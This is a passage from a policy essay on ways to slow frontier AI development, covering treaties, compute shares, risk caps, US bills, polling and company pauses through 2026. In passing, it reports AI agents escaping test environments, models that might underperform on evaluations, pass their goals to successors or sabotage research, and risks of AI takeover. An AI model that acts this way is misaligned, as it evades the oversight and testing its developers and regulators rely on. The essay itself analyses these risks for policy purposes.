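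*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, replies that the danger depends more on how well people understand alignment when the advance begins, and that the deal gives them years to learn. People could also choose not to go at full speed. This is a good reply if governments end the deal because they are satisfied with the research. If the deal collapses in a crisis, governments will know more about alignment but have much less time to use that knowledge, and each will fear that the other has already started to advance.

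Kokotajlo's team has a drastic answer to this, which it calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each would destroy its own computers to keep the other from capturing them, and both would return roughly to where they had started. It seems unlikely that a government would go through with this in the late 2030s, when those computers would be doing most of the country's work and providing most people's income. The threat of such a loss might deter cheating, but it would be a poor way to make progress reversible.

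MIRI's draft would let less capacity for rapid AI development build up during a halt, because it restricts research and lets the Executive Council limit how many chips factories make. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips and shutting down the supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. They decided against this because they thought the world would lose too many useful services and inspectors could probably keep track of the chips.

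A contributor to the discussion of Plan A proposed restricting the supply of chips and accepting slower progress in methods, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. There would be no large stock of unused chips at the end, but there would be less compute for what people want from AI now and for Plan A's many alignment researchers.

### Who would hold the power to enforce

Whoever can switch off other people's chips has leverage over them. Under MIRI's draft, the two governments on the Executive Council would appoint the head of the inspectorate, decide what research was legal and amend the agreement by themselves. Other countries could make recommendations. The same two governments would review whether an attack on a suspected violator had been justified. They would decide by consensus, so either could block a ruling against its own attack.

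Enforcement would also give governments more power over their own citizens. They would keep lists of AI researchers and have new reasons to search private buildings. The pressure to expand surveillance would grow as better methods let people develop dangerous AI on smaller computers. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that slowing progress tenfold under a long halt would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", partly because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be unclear.

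Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, somewhere between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse of a halt by giving inspectors narrow powers and putting several countries in charge of them. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would see a large and immediate increase in state power, with little to justify it.

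Plan A needs no world regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, but someone would still have to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch each other's compute but contains no procedures for making decisions. Such procedures would have to establish who decides that a model is safe enough to raise the ceiling, and what happens if American and Chinese experts disagree.

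The two governments would also have to agree on how strong each would be. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A wins China over by offering access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections cannot resolve this disagreement, because both sides could trust the inspectors completely and still want different terms. A government that feared superintelligence enough might accept parity with its rival, but Kokotajlo's own team gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance.

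Some smaller countries would have more say than the drafts suggest. Inspectors could not track chips from the factory without cooperation from the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC. Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might join the Executive Council, although Taiwan's disputed status would probably require a separate arrangement. A country with no chip industry and no large data centres would have little to bargain with, even though a failed halt could kill its people too.

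## Ways one country could slow its own AI companies

The United States could slow the leading AI companies without a treaty, because most of them are American and have to obey American law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways to do this. The government would begin with a temporary stop, which needs almost no preparation. It would then either ration companies' compute or make them use older models for AI research, and eventually cap the risk each company may take. After AI companies' employees asked for tools to pace the technology, the team behind Plan A spent less than a week on these ideas, which it calls tentative.

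### A stop, then shares of compute

In the simplest kind of stop, companies would be allowed to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. Any compute the customers didn't want would sit idle. Companies would go on earning money, but nobody could train a better model. Companies could still produce training data for later use, and their engineers would go on finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

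The government could let training resume on the condition that companies reserve minimum shares of their compute for other uses. For example, it might require at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The team assumes that useful ideas from the safety research would be worth another 5%, so a company that used to devote half its compute to making AI more capable would have the equivalent of 10%, a fifth of what it had before.

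The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from using the safety share for research that makes AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell such research from safety research, since most projects do some of both. But a company that used its safety share to find a better training method would pay for the whole experiment and then have to give the result to its competitors. Companies may still keep their best code out of published experiments, though, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest systems. The team would therefore start with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

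Auditors with extensive access to each company would check that its customers were real. A company could cheat by having a friendly firm use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back, so the team proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, though the team thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

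A bigger weakness of fixed shares is that a company can get back to its old level of research compute by building more data centres. If total compute tripled every year, that growth would cancel out a fivefold cut in about a year and a half. The team's forecasting model also suggests that most of the delay from fixed shares would come while AI is still fairly weak. The team would rather have the delay later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. Making companies sell 70% of their compute could also speed up the replacement of workers elsewhere, the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

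### Only older models for AI research

The alternative to shares is a rule that AI companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model would have a horizon about a sixth of the newest model's, or roughly five hours instead of 27. Customers could use a new model months before the company's own researchers could. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

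The team's model predicts faster progress under this rule than under the compute shares at first, and slower progress once AI is more capable, which is closer to what the team wants. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will burden companies very little.

Auditors would have to look at what each model was doing and decide whether that counted as AI research. Companies could describe research as testing or safety work if the rule exempted those. They might also hire a start-up to do the research with the newest model, so the rule would have to cover contractors. Regulators would need to decide whether an old model counts as new after a little extra training.

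### A cap of about 1% risk per month

Compute and the age of models are only rough guides to danger, so the team would ideally limit danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below, say, 1% a month.

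That figure comes from an example. The assessors think that AI would take 18 months at full speed to get from fully automating programming to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of takeover. They think regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, 18 months makes 54 company-months, so a constant monthly risk r for each company has to satisfy

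(1 − r)^54 = 0.6, which means r ≈ 0.9%.

The limit should probably be lower even on these assumptions, because 18 months is how long the period would last in a race at full speed. If regulation lengthened it by a year, three companies would have 90 company-months, and r would have to be about 0.6%. The team also expects less risk early on and more later, so the highest monthly limit would be above the average.

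The team admits that a 1% risk each month is enormous. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, while 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The monthly risks add up to 40%, which is what the team thinks the United States could achieve alone, but nobody has argued that this level is acceptable.

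A good risk cap would let a company go faster when it had strong evidence of safety, and would give it a reason to choose slower methods that make an AI's reasoning easier to read. If the company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the cap would require the company to withdraw the model, but a compute limit would not.

But this approach would depend on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates. METR's recent risk report on AI companies gave no numerical estimates. A government hostile to a particular company could also favour assessors who rated it as dangerous, which is a realistic worry after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Abuse of a compute limit that applies equally to everyone would be easier to spot.

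### Capping and taxing research compute

The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also wants to limit research compute, but by capping the amount each company could use in a year. A tax would begin at a level of use high enough to spare small firms and rise as a company approached its cap. A separate limit on single training runs would keep companies from using a whole year's allowance on one giant model. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they could manage faster progress safely.

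Limiting training runs alone would miss most of the research. By one estimate, for one company in one year, the final training run takes about 10% of research compute. The rest goes to work such as experiments, which produce most of the better methods. The cap is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. The tax lets companies continue their most valuable research if they are willing to pay for it.

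A company could evade the cap by recording research as customer use or by splitting into several firms. Regulators could compare its total compute with what its customers used, and a huge training run would be harder to disguise than many small experiments. felipecalerof acknowledges that the cap would still hold back only the leaders, so other companies would catch up.

The same post argues against six-month pauses. Extra time is most valuable in a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for people to study its dangers closely but is not yet very dangerous. A pause that ends before the window opens just moves it six months later, and the jump in progress that can follow a halt may even shorten it. This is a good objection if people do nothing useful in those six months, but they could use the time to pass laws or train auditors. The AI Futures Project also thinks slowing down early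 would teach regulators how to do it and set a precedent. felipecalerof also accepts that a full pause could be right if there were no good warning signs of dangerous capabilities.

### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale, where companies usually charge by the token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). They want the tax to protect government revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers, and argue that governments could enforce it through existing ways of regulating compute. The loss of revenue could be serious, because the United States gets over three quarters of its tax revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, which opposes the idea.

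A token tax is a poorly targeted way to slow dangerous AI. felipecalerof points out that the danger comes mostly from more capable models, not from more people using them, and that a flat tax falls equally on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. A tax on sales also misses a company's use of its own models. It would make selling AI less profitable but leave research untaxed, which is nearly the reverse of the AI Futures Project's 70% rule. It would still slow research indirectly, because companies fund research partly from sales.

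felipecalerof proposes a higher tax on more capable models to slow job losses. The tax would work only if the most capable models are the ones that replace people and customers can't avoid it by downloading a free model and running it themselves.

### Data-centre moratoriums

Of these measures, American governments have widely adopted only moratoriums on data centres, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. New York's one-year moratorium was the first imposed by a state, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, which blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, paused new permits for 18 months for sites that use 25 megawatts or more, S&P Global (2026) reported.

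Maine's legislature voted in April to freeze approvals for data centres above 20 megawatts until October 2027, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, according to Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026), but the bill never became law. McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* also lists failed bills in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma. Oregon took the milder step of suspending a property tax break for new data centres, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026).

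The $64 billion measures delayed construction, and it is hard to tell whether AI itself advanced more slowly. Industry groups told Maine's lawmakers that projects would go to neighbouring states, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). EUCI's *States move to adopt data center rules* reports that developers in Texas, the fastest-growing market, were adding 6.5 gigawatts of capacity. That equals 260 sites of the size that Montgomery County paused. Many moratoriums also end once a local government writes permanent rules on matters such as noise and water, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

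The size limits come from concerns about power grids. If each H100 chip and its cooling use 1,000 watts, a site just under Maine's proposed limit could run 20,000 chips. Those chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 14 hours.

A national moratorium on new data centres would prevent developers from moving their projects to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills to halt data-centre projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI regulation, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Such a ban would be easy to check, but felipecalerof objects that it would hurt hospitals and scientists who use AI as much as the companies training new models, and existing data centres could keep training models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues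 from the left that stopping construction does nothing to give the public a say in how AI develops. The Sanders bill partly addresses this objection, because it would give developers who wanted to build again a reason to press Congress for regulation.

### What the bills in Congress would let a regulator stop

In December 2026 Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states keep their own stronger laws.

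| Proposal | What the regulator could stop | Who would test the models | Limits on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | No |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent organisations | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models that fail government standards, and any model in an emergency | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

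The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Better training methods would weaken a fixed threshold like this, as they would a treaty limit. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a company that needs approval only to release a model could still use it for its own research, the activity that most worries the AI Futures Project.

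The SAFE AI Act would cover that research. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict the inputs to development, which would presumably include compute. The regulator could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill could therefore provide the legal basis for compute shares, a nine-month rule or felipecalerof's cap. Its sponsors call the emergency power "targeted" and limit it to models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

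The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI takes the same time to go from automating programming to superhuman expertise. The team's median forecasts for the start of that period range from 2027 to 2030. If the earliest is right, the regulator might be able to stop a model well before it had any power to slow one down.

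A narrower House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Clear legal powers would also protect the companies. The Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for responding to an earlier crisis with improvised and possibly unlawful powers that gave the affected company no due process.

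The EU and China already have some power to restrict AI, but their rules mainly control what reaches the public. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they refuse. However, the Act mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could sway opinion, and let regulators suspend a service, but they don't cover AI that a company uses only internally. The EU also could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States, even if it kept the company's models out of Europe.

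### Whether slowing at home only helps rivals

The usual objection is that if the United States slows down, someone else will win. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that powerful countries set the safety rules, so a country that gave up its lead would also give up its influence over how the world uses AI.

The AI Futures Project replies that China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use methods that Americans discovered. The team estimates that America leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to close the gap if American companies stopped. On those figures, China would advance at a third to two thirds of its present speed without new American work to copy. American companies might then be able to slow down by a third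 and keep their lead, or by more if China's speed fell to the lower end of that range.

American companies also can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. The team thinks that slowing down while greatly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. China might also choose to slow down. Officials who had already regulated American companies would be better prepared to negotiate a treaty.

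felipecalerof is more cautious, and expects the United States to be able to slow down alone only if its lead grows. The year is also just an estimate, and it would shrink if Chinese researchers found good methods of their own. The AI Futures Project's answer is that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It would need to notice in time, which would be difficult if the Chinese project were secret. The two countries would then be racing with almost no lead between them, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution.

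## What the public and experts say they want

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) chose "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

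People held this view well before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The September poll found about the same share, but 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the September poll picked a speed. Without the unsure, Pew's figure would be 75%, so the two polls can't show whether the escape changed anyone's mind. In August 2023, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI down, according to a digest of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026).

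Other attitudes have moved more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025.

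### How the alternative changes the answer

Slowing AI down appeals to people until they have to give something up for it, and pollsters ask about different trade-offs. Some pollsters may also have a stake in the answer. For example, the AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), works on AI regulation. The table compares the institute's questions with those in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

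| Poll | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Americans | Slow development that gets AI right, or fast development with mistakes | 77% slow, 23% fast |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
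| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Americans | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour |

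The two June questions are the most useful, because the same pollster asked both of the same sample. Support for a ban fell by 42 points when people could choose safety standards instead. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, which is close to what the ban would have required. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they have no alternative to choose.

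The question also made the standards sound very good by describing them as guardrails that would keep AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Voters who chose them may have wanted the same safety as the ban's supporters and believed that standards would provide it with fewer downsides. Support for a ban might rise if researchers told the public that standards alone could not keep superintelligence under control, but the June survey did not test this. The AI Policy Institute also drew its sample from people who had signed up to answer online surveys, which is less reliable than recruiting people at random, as AP-NORC does.

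Mentioning China seems to make little difference. The Fox News poll question gave people a patriotic reason to hurry, and they preferred caution by about the same margin as in the Axios poll, which mentioned breakthroughs, although the polls' different wording makes this only a rough comparison. The result fits people's stated priorities. Slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government's AI policy to focus on competing with China, and the think tank Third Way found that this came last among voters' concerns. But according to Gallup's summary of its 2025 research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Americans favour both American progress in AI and rules for safety.

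The case for building data centres is stronger when it cites both China and jobs. Navigator Research tested two replies to that argument. A promise to build data centres while protecting consumers and the environment beat it by 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction beat it by only 4.

Expected job losses give people another reason to want AI to slow down. In the Gallup survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Far fewer fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked employed people about losing either their job or some of their hours because of AI, 41% were worried.

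In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. A year earlier, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. People with that worry may be content with tests and security rules, and have little reason to want a halt unless they also fear the AI itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but still wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

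How much weight people give the medical benefits is harder to judge from these polls. The Axios question referred only vaguely to "breakthroughs" that going slowly might delay. Bostrom's argument about the people who would die during a delay might persuade more respondents if a pollster described a particular cure and how many years a halt would postpone it.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, the same share as in Italy and well above the median of 34%. In South Korea the figure was 16%. In a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults supported banning AI smarter than humans, but this result probably depends on the alternative respondents are offered as much as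 it did in America.

Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. It found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos' online sample in China is more urban and educated than the general population, and a person who likes AI products may still want a treaty on superintelligence. Chinese voters also can't remove a government that ignores them. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether Beijing would agree to a halt, though it suggests Chinese leaders face less public pressure to seek one than American leaders do.

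### What the experts expect

Expert surveys are older, and AI has changed more since then than public opinion has. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The inconsistency suggests that many researchers did not have a settled number in mind. The questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely researchers thought it was that people would survive but lose their influence.

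The researchers also disagreed about the speed of progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress, and 27% said the speed at the time. The American public was much more united in 2023, though it was asked a simpler question.

Forecasters with good records were less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well, gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. The extinction estimates rested partly on expectations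 of AI progress that turned out to be much too slow, though this does not prove the estimates wrong.

Experts can be optimistic about AI and still want tighter rules. When Pew surveyed American AI experts in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the two groups were about equally likely to worry that the government would not regulate AI enough. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 is a sign of the same attitude, though its signatories were self-selected and can't be taken to represent the whole field.

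The chance of an effective international agreement is even harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like its own Plan A at 5–20%. This is one small team's guess, but it deserves some weight because advocates usually have a reason to make their plan sound likely, and this team rated its own plan unlikely.

### Whether voters would act on it

Most Americans voted mainly on issues other than AI in November 2026. In an AP-NORC survey the month before, which let people name several issues, 85% named the economy among the most important for their vote, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that when voters had to pick the single most important issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which leaves about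 3 in 10 for everything else.

In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff thought that AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). A member of Congress who hears this from staff has little reason to spend a year on an AI bill, even one that most voters would support.

Data centres are the partial exception. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one built nearby. People can see a data centre and worry about its effect on their electricity bill, which may be why more than 100 local governments acted before Congress did. But most Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area still voted for Republican candidates.

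A politician could change this. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could gain a lot by convincing the public that it has the right approach. A serious accident could also quickly make AI more important to voters, most of whom already favour restrictions.

Gilens and Page found that public support has often failed to produce laws that economic elites opposed. AI policy may be more open to public influence because elites disagree about it, and public opinion is more likely to matter when powerful people are already on both sides. Some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders note, while President Trump has resisted one because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

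### Wanting less AI and using more of it

Americans use AI more as they come to like it less. In March 2026, 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, and the share who said they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%, according to a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026). Young adults show the contrast most clearly. Gallup found that 47% of people under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and that young people have become more negative while adopting the technology. (The AI Policy Institute found voters under 35 the least concerned of any age group, perhaps because it asked a different question of a less reliable sample.)

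People who tell pollsters they want AI slowed but keep using chatbots are not necessarily hypocrites. Someone who quits loses a useful tool and barely slows AI development, much as a driver who sells their car barely reduces traffic. But the subscriptions of millions of people help pay for the next model, which works against what they say they want.

So far, heavy use of AI has not weakened the wish for regulation. Third Way found that even daily users overwhelmingly think some regulation is necessary, and Navigator Research found the same among AI's heaviest users and biggest fans. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the people who use AI most are optimistic about what it will do for the country, but much less so about jobs, privacy or a data centre nearby. Heavy use could still weaken support for regulation, because people don't want to lose something they rely on, but many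 proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty, would not take their tools away.

In the poll where 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. If that share grows, more people will form their opinions about AI policy using products made by the companies the policy would restrict.

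## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to December 2026

Polls can encourage politicians to slow AI, but someone still has to stop a training run or a release. Since 2023, people have tried to make that happen through open letters, company pauses, government orders, diplomacy and a lawsuit, though only some of them had the power to order a stop themselves.

### Appeals from outside the companies

In March 2023, campaigners asked AI companies for a six-month pause, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree. More than 30,000 people signed their letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. The campaigners got publicity but had almost no leverage. No leading company announced a pause, and in May Google said that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company in July, before the six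 months were up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5. OpenAI may therefore have done, for a while, roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons.

The October 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that it had over 50,000 signatures soon after its launch and described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. Such a coalition could help a politician propose a ban without looking partisan. But more than a year later, none of the three main AI bills in Congress would ban superintelligence.

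### Appeals from inside the companies

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic could have stopped its own training, but not anyone else's. In the same month it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to stop alone, but the call did little to constrain Anthropic, since nobody could have set up such a mechanism in time to interrupt its plans.

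Employees of several companies followed on 28 July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say how fast AI should advance or what would justify slowing it. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

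The signatories had more leverage than any earlier group, because the companies could not easily replace them. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did several of Anthropic's founders. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count quoted by thezvi. Those percentages are of all staff, including sales staff and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. But the signatories did not threaten to strike or resign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

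Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. It begins by saying that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed", and he replied that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi thinks a blunter text would have lost too many signatures. All four appeals fit this trade-off between bluntness and support. The outsiders asked for a six-month stop and then a ban, while the people who could have stopped the work asked for help preparing to slow down later.

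Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was partly a company position as well as a protest by staff. The industry was also campaigning for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Four days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter supporting them. Willison reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The two letters are compatible, but open weights make pacing harder because a developer cannot take back a model it has released. Meta was divided too. On the day its chief scientist signed the pacing statement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

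In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, using leverage that the statement had left unused, and urged researchers at other companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger. One, Samuel Marks, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will win. A single resignation does little to slow a company with thousands of staff, and the person who leaves loses whatever influence they had inside. But within days Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists the resignations among several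 things that came before this change of tone.

### Government orders that stopped a release

The US government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could still stop the release of a leading model. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks before it restored access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Nolan describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency.

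Both companies complied, which is strong evidence against the claim that governments have already lost control of the industry. An American company has its staff, bank accounts and most of its customers within reach of American law. It also keeps its best models on computers it controls, so officials can tell it to switch off access and check whether it does. They could not have done this with an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded. Willison thinks the 235 companies wrote their letter partly to prevent limits on such models, and finds their concern reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. The companies argue that closed models leave a few providers in control of critical technology, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open ones.

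The restrictions were a weaker test of whether a government could slow AI development. The models already existed, and the companies could still use them for research while keeping them from customers. A limit on releases also would not have prevented the July escape, which began during an internal test. The restrictions lasted only weeks. By August both companies were going through a voluntary federal review of new models, whose details the government had not published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A voluntary review works as long as a company thinks the government might otherwise compel it, and the summer's orders probably made that threat believable.

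### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused development work twice in 2026, each time after AI agents had got past the limits of their training or test environments. The company also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the earlier pause, and *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes the scope of the later one.

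| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause announced on 25 September |
|---|---|---|
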